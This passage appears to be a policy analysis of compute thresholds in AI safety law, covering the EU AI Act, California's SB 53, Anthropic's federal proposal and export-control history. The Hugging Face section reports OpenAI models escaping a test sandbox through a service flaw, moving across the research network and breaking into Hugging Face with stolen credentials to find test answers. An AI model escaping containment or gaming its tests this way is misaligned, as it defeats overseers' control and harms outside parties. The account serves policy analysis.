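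After the first open-weight release, a capability becomes even easier to use. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models from a year or less before. A capability that appears in a closed model in January could therefore be available in a free download by summer and in a model that runs on a home computer by the following winter.

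Some defences work on a much shorter timescale. In October 2026, Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into attacks. The fixes were already public in the browser's source code but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, each needing only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 apiece. It was six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but that lag did not protect users who were still waiting for the fixes. Browser makers can respond by shipping fixes faster, but hospitals and water companies with old equipment often can't update it any sooner.

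A lower threshold would not automatically lengthen these periods. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, are Chinese companies. An American or European law can delay their releases only if it applies to foreign developers and they comply. It is more likely to delay a release by a company like Amazon, whose open-weight model was about three months further behind.

### Distillation

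The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told a California working group that distillation and the use of more compute when a model runs could give regulators reason to cover models below a threshold. Both add capability that the model's own training compute does not reflect.

The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this closes very little of the gap that distillation opens, because generating text takes far less compute than training the model that generates it. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters would therefore use 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^11, or 10^23 FLOP, to write 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. If training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP, counting the synthetic data adds only a thousandth of that to the student's total under the Act.

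If a law added all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total, almost any small model that had learned from a large one would be above the threshold, however little it had gained. A regulator would also have to know where the training data came from, and developers who distil without permission have good reason to hide that.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the open-weight models' progress comes from distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the release of K3.1 Pro, reports that three American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all acted against the practice in 2026. Moonshot denied that K3 was a copy and credited its own changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, which is some evidence against the claim that distillation was the only source of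 progress. But Moonshot could have made real architectural advances and also used other models' outputs, and it may have collected those outputs before the defences were strengthened.

### Computation when a model answers

A user who pays for more computation can let a finished model reason for longer or try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

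1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to check, as with an exploit that either works or doesn't. They don't help if the model can never solve the problem. Real attempts are rarely independent, so this calculation gives an upper estimate of the benefit.

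The amounts of inference compute are tiny compared with a training run. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so $1,000 buys 100 million tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to produce them, which is one five-millionth of 10^26 FLOP. Counting this compute towards the training threshold would therefore change nothing, even where an attack would have failed without it.

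Test results also depend on how much computation the tester uses. A developer who tests a model with $10 of computation per task may honestly report that it can't do something that a user could make it do with $1,000. The company behind a closed model can at least monitor and limit very heavy use, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented incident of 2026 involved one of the largest developers. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, during an internal test.

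KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure how good its models were at hacking. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to get out, and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, to look for the test answers. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

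OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) attribute that to the definition of a "critical safety incident", which California shares with New York and Illinois, rather than to the 10^26 threshold. Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

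KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. They say it is arguable whether the models deceived anyone or simply used every means available. The catastrophe condition looks hardest to meet, since the damage was small and nobody was hurt. Even if OpenAI had to report, the law requires little more than the date and a short summary.

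The accounts of the incident don't give either model's training compute. After Anthropic's disclosure, it is a real possibility that both models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, that would be a further reason why no report was due, because the deception clause covers only frontier models, which California defines by the threshold. But even with a lower threshold, no report would have been due, because what happened didn't meet the definition of an incident.

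Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier safety bill in 2024 partly because its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" while smaller models escaped attention. In the Hugging Face case, however, a leading company's newest models caused the harm before at least one of them was on the market, and even a law aimed at leading companies may not have required a report. OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentioned dozens of recent incidents.

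Wider coverage would probably not have prevented the break-in. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, attributed the escape to the indirect route to the internet that OpenAI had left open. Stricter isolation might have closed that route, but SB 53 lets each company design its own safety practices. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law's purpose is to produce evidence about risks for later policy. A mandatory report on the earlier GitHub escape might have warned other companies about weak sandboxes, but it would have come too late for Hugging Face because developers have 15 days to notify the state.

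### Misuse of open-weight models

Misuse of open-weight models is closer to what supporters of a falling threshold fear. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits show how cheaply such a model can produce working attacks, though they come from a test rather than a real attack.

Safeguards on some of these models are weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses. The Decoder reports that AISI calls the danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also stresses the privacy and cost benefits of open models.

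An attack using one of these models would not by itself show that the compute threshold was too high to cover it, because a model that is cheap to use may still have taken a lot of compute to train. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it, since its developer has already paid for the training. By the rough estimate above, Kimi K3 would be over the European threshold. To tell whether a lower threshold would have made a difference, an investigator would need to know which model the attacker used and how much compute its training took.

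Showing that coverage would have prevented the harm is harder still. A duty to test GLM-5.2 would have revealed that it complied with dangerous requests. Only a further duty to add safeguards or withhold the parameters could change what attackers can download, and they might then choose another model. Researchers could get some evidence by comparing attacks before and after a developer strengthens its safeguards. They could do this with Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, whose hacking skills the company decided to weaken, if investigators record which models attackers use.

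The incidents that become public are also a poor sample. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment, which may reflect their openness more than their safety. A small developer might not notice a similar failure. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with any AI company, so investigators have to identify the model from traces on the victim's machines, which may not be possible.

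Attackers could also buy resold access to a closed model. Its developer may already be above every proposed threshold, in which case the failure would be in the company's account controls. If ordinary security measures would stop most attacks made with cheap models, governments may protect people better by enforcing those measures than by supervising hundreds of extra developers.

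## How existing laws set and revise their thresholds

Legislators have mostly postponed the choice between raising and lowering their compute thresholds. They picked a number, told an official to review it, and worded the aim of the review so that it can support either choice. American export rules have taken a clearer direction, with officials repeatedly raising the limits on the computers companies could export from the 1990s on because faster machines had become common.

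### The American line of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations that state legislators later adopted. Companies that trained a model above it had to report this to the federal government, along with how they protected the model's parameters and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of that speed.

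No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP at the time. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so the order was aimed at future models trained with nearly five times as much compute. European negotiators wanted to cover models that already existed, and two months later they settled on 10^25. The European Commission said then that this threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

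The executive order treated 10^26 as a placeholder. It required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, without specifying whether the thresholds should rise or fall. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26 for models and, by its estimate, would have covered at most 15 companies. The proposal relaxed one condition for clusters by raising the minimum network speed between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

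President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. A month later, xAI released Grok-3, the first model publicly known to exceed the order's threshold of 10^26. It is therefore unknown whether the department would have changed the threshold once models began to cross it.

### A European definition that follows the best models

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model has such capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

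The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. Aramco might do this for Metabrain, which is barely above the threshold and does not seem to rival the leading models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

The Commission can still bring a model below 10^25 under the rules by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It uses criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, and could designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 without changing the threshold for other models.

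Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might make this necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computation could be a reason to raise it if the aim is to keep the number of covered models small.

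The definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it, because the most advanced models keep improving. A model that matched the leaders of 2024 may be far behind those of 2026. At first sight, efficiency gains should offset some of the increase. But they cancel out if all developers use the same methods and the largest run produces the most capable model. Take the earlier symbols, with methods improving g-fold a year and the largest run growing s-fold. After t years, the effective compute of the best model has grown by a factor of (g × s)^t. A developer who wants to match it also has methods that are g^t times as efficient, so the compute required is

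T(t) = T0 × (g × s)^t / g^t = T0 × s^t

This is the rising rule, under which the threshold should rise 4-fold if the largest training run grows 4-fold in a year, whether methods improved 3-fold or 16-fold. On this reading, algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the European threshold only when it lets developers build the most advanced models with less compute than before.

Something like that seems to have happened in 2025 and 2026. When negotiators chose 10^25, the largest known run, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, had used five times that much compute. Grok 4's used about 50 times the threshold, so a Commission that looked only at the largest run could justify a tenfold increase, to 10^26. But that increase would remove the presumption from the frontier-advancing Claude models in Kaplan's disclosure, which plainly meet the definition in Article 3(64). The definition favours a higher threshold in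 principle, but current models allow a smaller increase than the largest run suggests.

A supporter of a falling threshold can point to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. They list dangers such as making it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, which remain when a better model comes out. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which it ties to the most advanced models. For a while, the Commission could cover models that reach a dangerous capability with less compute, as long as they came close to the most advanced ones. Covering such a model years later, when it is far behind, would probably require different wording in the Act.

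The Commission can change the number fairly quickly by legislative standards. It adopts a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission had not used this power by July 2025, when it issued guidelines for model developers that kept the figure of 10^25. By then, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold, compared with the one or two that the Commission had named in 2023.

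### What California counts

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology, which must review the definition, explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model.

This wording appears to settle one of the accounting questions that Anthropic's disclosure raised. In the earlier example of a base model with three updates, California's definition counts the compute for the whole sequence, so the third update comes to 1.2 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. A company that keeps training from its earlier models may cross the threshold without any single run near 10^26. But the definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European count includes.

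A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26, but most of its duties apply only to its frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving their other foundation models. If Anthropic has one model above the threshold, it must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for that model, but not for a Claude model below the threshold, even one that advanced the frontier of capability.

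### Who may move California's number

Successive drafts of California's legislation gave state officials less and less power over the threshold. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024 and included in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, would have let a state agency set the compute figure by regulation. The bill's original definition would have applied only until the agency acted. In July 2025, SB 53 still allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of a covered developer by rulemaking. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this would keep the bill responsive to technological advances. By September, legislators had removed that power, along with other provisions that opponents disliked.

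They replaced it with a yearly review. The statute (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*) requires the Department of Technology to recommend whether and how to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which must pass a bill to change the definitions. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change recommended in January 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. During that year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 3-fold at the rate measured up to 2023, or 16-fold at the median catch-up rate.

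The department must aim to define "frontier model" so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must also keep the definition of "frontier developer" focused on companies at the frontier, and that of "large frontier developer" on well-resourced ones. This is the clearest focus on leading companies in any of these laws. If "frontier" means the models that used the most compute, the department should recommend a higher threshold as training runs grow. If it means the most capable models, Anthropic's disclosure supports a lower threshold.

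Neither meaning lets the department keep covering a capability once it has spread to small developers. The Legislature foresaw this problem and left it for later. According to a finding in the bill (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and may then need additional legislation. Advocates of a falling threshold can cite this finding as a reason for a new law, but not for changing the number in the yearly review.

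*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report on which the Legislature based SB 53, was more open to change, advising policymakers to be ready to revise or replace the metric as well as its value. A recommendation to define frontier models by test results, for example, would fit the department's mandate if the tests identified the leading models.

### How the review criteria affect the choice

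The statute gives the department five things to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and governments
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them
- how complicated it is to work out whether the law applies
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer

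Europe's threshold is a tenth of California's, which is a reason to lower California's. A federal definition would matter more, because the department must align with one as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Congress has not adopted one, though a bill could change that. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan released an updated draft in November.

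The need to tell developers early and simply whether a run is covered favours a number known in advance over a threshold tied automatically to the largest training run, even though the latter would fit the word "frontier" best. A developer planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP can already compare it with a threshold of 10^26. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, the developer would need to know how much compute every competitor had used, and companies now publish little about their training. A competitor could also move the threshold while the developer's run was under way.

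A falling threshold passes this test if the law publishes a schedule, because developers would know years ahead that the threshold would be, say, 3 × 10^25 in 2028. A threshold that followed the least compute needed to train a model with some dangerous capability would do worse, because developers could not predict when somebody would find a way to do it with less. The yearly review could combine the two approaches by using new measurements to choose each year's threshold and announcing it before the year began.

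Outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model meets any compute threshold, as the uncertain estimates for existing models show. Verification gets harder as the threshold falls, because outsiders know less about small training runs. Capability tests are easier for outsiders to repeat once a model is released, but a developer can't run them before training begins. The criteria therefore support keeping compute in the definition, possibly with a capability test for released models that fall below the threshold.

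The department stopped collecting public input at the end of May 2026, so commenters could not address the break-in at Hugging Face in July or Anthropic's disclosure in December. Under the statute, the department must assess "recent evidence", so it may consider both, but the disclosure came less than a month before its deadline. A copy of the state's tracking page, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed by August 2026. The page lists a due date for every year up to 2039.

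### The proposals of November 2026

In November, before the department's deadline, California's Government Operations Agency published a separate report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts. The report resulted from the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, which referred to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI and to AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures.

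The Governor of California summarised its main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies", replacing the safety frameworks that companies now write for themselves, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and prepare ways to shut down their models. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these recommendations includes a figure for training compute or a proposal to raise or lower the 10^26 threshold.

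They could still change what the threshold does. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, a developer would have to follow the baseline standards whatever the size of its training runs, which amounts to lowering the threshold to zero for those standards. But the same announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the agency may have meant all companies covered by the existing law. Under the literal reading, independent tests at every stage of training would be a manageable expense for Anthropic or OpenAI but could cost a start-up more than the training itself.

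The proposed shutdown power depends even less on compute. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), state officials could order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they considered dangerous. They could shut down a small model if they had evidence that it was dangerous. But they would be more likely to have such evidence for a model whose developer has to report, so the level of the compute threshold would still affect how well the power worked.

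All of this needs legislation. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor will receive the November proposals and the department's first recommendations at about the same time. Meanwhile, the existing law leaves much to decide. The Carnegie Endowment includes which companies to cover among the early implementation choices that will shape California's policy for years.

### New York and Illinois

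New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that exceeded that figure and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these with more than $5 million of compute. At the training prices estimated earlier, $5 million buys roughly 4 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the distillation clause would have covered models below even the European threshold. When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including a $500 million revenue floor for developers.

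Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the Carnegie Endowment says that California's SB 53 inspired the other two. The duties differ. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. CSIS also finds that American bills often use a high training threshold.

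This imitation makes 10^26 harder to change, even though the figure began as a federal placeholder chosen before any model had reached it. Developers that operate nationally would prefer one definition, and a state that lowered its threshold alone would face complaints about creating a patchwork of rules.

### Export limits that rose with the market

The United States has much longer experience with thresholds on computer performance. During the 1990s, companies needed a licence to export fast computers to many countries, because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The Commerce Department measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

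In 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The table shows the limits for the third tier, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Exporters needed a licence for computers faster than these limits.

| Date of decision | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
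| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, and the military one 95-fold. Officials made no increases for almost four years, then made five in two and a half years. By 1999 ordinary desktop computers were reaching the limits, and Apple advertised that its new Power Mac G4 was fast enough to come under export controls. The administration promised to review the limits every six months. One A100 chip can perform roughly 1,600 times as many operations a second as the last figure in the table, though the two measures count operations differently.

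Officials argued mainly that if buyers could get a computer of a certain speed almost anywhere, an American licence requirement would cost American companies sales without keeping the machine from anyone. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the 1995 decision in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). It found that officials had relied on a Stanford University study. The study estimated that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997, so the civilian limit was based partly on a forecast.

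The auditors said that the study offered little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and that it had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. A 1997 law already required the president to justify increases by reporting on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. In *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002), the same office criticised the justification for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, which again concentrated on availability.

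Officials could make the same mistake when raising an AI threshold. They can see that a capability has spread much more easily than they can predict what people will do with it, so they may treat its spread as evidence of how it will be used. California's review criteria do not specifically require an estimate of the added risk from a higher threshold. Congress asked for something similar in 1997, but the answers it received were weak.

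The export limits also became easier to get around. The audit report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) pointed out that a foreign buyer could link many slower computers into one powerful system. The limit applied to each machine, even though the danger came from their combined performance. AI laws have a similar weakness if they count only the compute used in a model's own training run and leave out the compute used to train its teacher model.

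The Commerce Department adopted a new measure of computer speed in 2006 and continued to raise the limit, from 0.75 weighted teraflops that year to 29 in 2018, a 39-fold increase. But it has also tightened a performance limit. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of AI chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections that stayed within the rules. A year later, the department dropped the connection test and brought both chips under control because the existing limit no longer served its purpose of keeping China from training leading AI models.

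Wide availability is a better reason to raise an export limit than to raise a threshold for safety duties. An export licence is meant to keep certain buyers from getting a machine, and it achieves nothing if they can get the same machine elsewhere. A duty to test a new model or report incidents can still be useful when other developers have similar models, because the government learns how this model behaves and whether its safeguards work. The duty to protect a model's parameters from theft is the most similar to an export control, because it serves no purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model.

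### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's Commerce Department applied that logic to AI models in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Framework limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model parameters. A company would have needed a licence to send the parameters of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. Open-weight models were exempt because their parameters were already public. Closed models were also exempt if they were less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

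This second exemption made the rule's threshold rise with the best open model rather than with the largest training run. It had no effect at first, because Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model with a good compute figure, was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and closed models below that level already needed no licence. If someone had later published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, weaker closed models could have been exported without a licence, with no new decision from the department.

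How quickly the exemption would have grown depends on how "powerful" is defined. The exemption might still have no effect if the measure is training compute, because the best open-weight models of late 2026 probably used less than 10^26 operations. If the measure is ability, it would already cover some of the strongest closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, so Anthropic could have exported Fable 5.1's parameters without a licence about two months after the model's release.

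For export controls, that result makes sense as long as the index measures the abilities that matter. A foreign laboratory gains little from Fable 5.1's parameters if it can download a better model. But because Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, a closed model with a lower overall score could still be better at hacking, and the exemption would cover it too. A regulator using this design would have to compare the models on each dangerous capability separately.

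Nobody saw how the exemption worked in practice, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the framework. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

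## What companies, officials and advocates argued in 2026

The United States has had no federal compute threshold for safety reporting since President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. Two proposals in June 2026 would have restored one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Maldonado notes that the draft's definition of a frontier model matches California's, which sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations that would apply only to large developers.

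Most people arguing about these figures have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it proposed, but so would its main rivals. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it stood to gain from a predictable law. David Sacks, who attacked the lower figure, is an investor and a former adviser to the Trump administration. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to check the claims each relies on.

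### Anthropic's two-part test

Anthropic (2026) set out its proposal in a document called the *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have duties only if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

California's test counts all of a company's revenue, so Aramco would meet it on oil sales alone. To meet Anthropic's test, Aramco would need a large AI business or a very large AI research budget. The spending part of Anthropic's test would also cover a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but not yet sold anything, which California's test would miss.

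Huxiu counts five companies that meet both conditions today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the same five, though with less certainty about Meta. Both lists are probably too short, since Amazon almost certainly spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and its Ergo model may have passed 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI knew of only twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and some of those were small, so the number of companies that meet both conditions today is unlikely to be much more than a dozen.

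Anthropic has wanted to exempt small companies for some time. Its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* excluded start-ups and combined compute with training cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it justified such exemptions by saying that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first reason has weakened as followers have caught up with the leaders within months, but the second still holds.

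Anthropic's proposed duties go further than California's. A covered company would publish a safety framework and certify each year that it had complied. Every six months it would also publish a report on the risks from its models, which an independent evaluator would review. The report would include every model the company offers to customers, so a small Claude model would appear in it even if training took less than 10^25 FLOP. In California, most duties apply only to models above the compute threshold. The threshold in Anthropic's plan therefore has more effect on which companies have duties than on which of their models are examined.

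### The leaked bill and its rivals

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the draft as an incomplete translation of the June framework into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. Huxiu also attributes the two-part test to the draft, but takes the figures from the framework.

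Obernolte and Trahan introduced their own bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, traces it to a discussion draft from June. If the bill kept the California wording of the Great American AI Act, it would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's draft would reach models trained with a tenth as much compute.

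Anthropic's draft had a lower compute threshold, but it was not the stricter bill. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators could certify themselves. These provisions angered safety advocates. Cimino defended the harm figures by saying they came directly from California law. The compute threshold did not, and Sacks, from the other side of the debate, complained about that.

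### Who could change the figure

Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, after hearing from industry, academics and others. It does not specify whether the agency could change the numbers itself or would only advise Congress. It suggests that rulemaking could keep guidance up to date "as the frontier advances", and asks for safeguards against too much discretion. It acknowledges that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future, but suggests addressing this with a threshold based on capabilities rather than a lower compute figure.

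The proposal is therefore a one-time cut to a lower, fixed threshold. If the federal threshold of 10^26 had fallen 3-fold a year from October 2023, it would have reached 10^25 around the end of 2025, about six months before Anthropic published its framework. At the 1.9-fold rate found in small experiments, it would reach 10^25 in mid-2027, and at the median catch-up rate of 16-fold, it would have reached it in August 2024. A tenfold cut in 2026 is roughly what a 3-fold annual decline would have produced by then. But if the threshold then stayed fixed, two more years of 3-fold annual efficiency gains would offset most of the cut.

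The power to revise the threshold would matter more in a federal law than it does in California's. Hashim reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. A single threshold would apply nationwide, and California's yearly review would have little effect. Hashim also criticises Anthropic's draft as rigid, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the rules. If only Congress could change the compute threshold too, one set too high or too low could stay in place for years. Cimino has since promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

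### Sacks's objection

Sacks replied to the leak a day later in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but he expected the bill as written to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

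Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called again for federal legislation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on how developers build, test and protect their models, and that this matters more as more developers can build powerful ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks replied that leading models are associated with roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25, so rules meant for them would also cover developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than their smaller rivals.

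Sacks has also argued that small, focused models hold down the prices of closed-model companies by offering quick, useful answers for less. If a safety law written by Anthropic discouraged such models, Anthropic would face less competition. And because the compute threshold would stay fixed while chips get cheaper, more companies could afford to cross it every year, even if none were near the frontier.

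Neither the surviving text of the October post nor EconoTimes' summary mentions the size test. The omission is serious because a start-up that earns $20 million and spends $50 million on research would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, no matter how much compute it used.

### Growing companies and the size test

Sacks's word "eventually" still matters because successful start-ups grow. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that triples every year would pass $500 million in just over two years. The compute condition would then do little to exclude it, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million to $14 million at the prices estimated earlier, or 1.4 to 2.8% of $500 million. After five more years of cheaper chips, the run would cost $2 million to $4 million. Practically any company large enough to meet the size test could afford to cross the compute line, so in the long run the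 size test would almost entirely determine which companies are covered.

The $500 million threshold would still leave out most start-ups, because most never earn that much from any source. The law would cover "most of Silicon Valley" by number of companies only if legislators dropped the size test. Sacks has a better case if coverage is measured by share of the industry's revenue. Anthropic doesn't define "AI-derived revenue", and as software companies build AI into all their products, more of their income could count. The inflation adjustment would offset rising prices but not the industry's growth.

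It also matters who counts as the developer of a modified model. Many software companies further train open-weight models for their own products. When a company modifies an earlier model, California's law adds the compute from the original training run to the total. Kimi K3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so if a federal law did the same, a modest amount of further training could put a large software company over the threshold. The one-third rule in the European guidelines avoids this. Anthropic's framework has no such rule, and adding one would address much of Sacks's concern.

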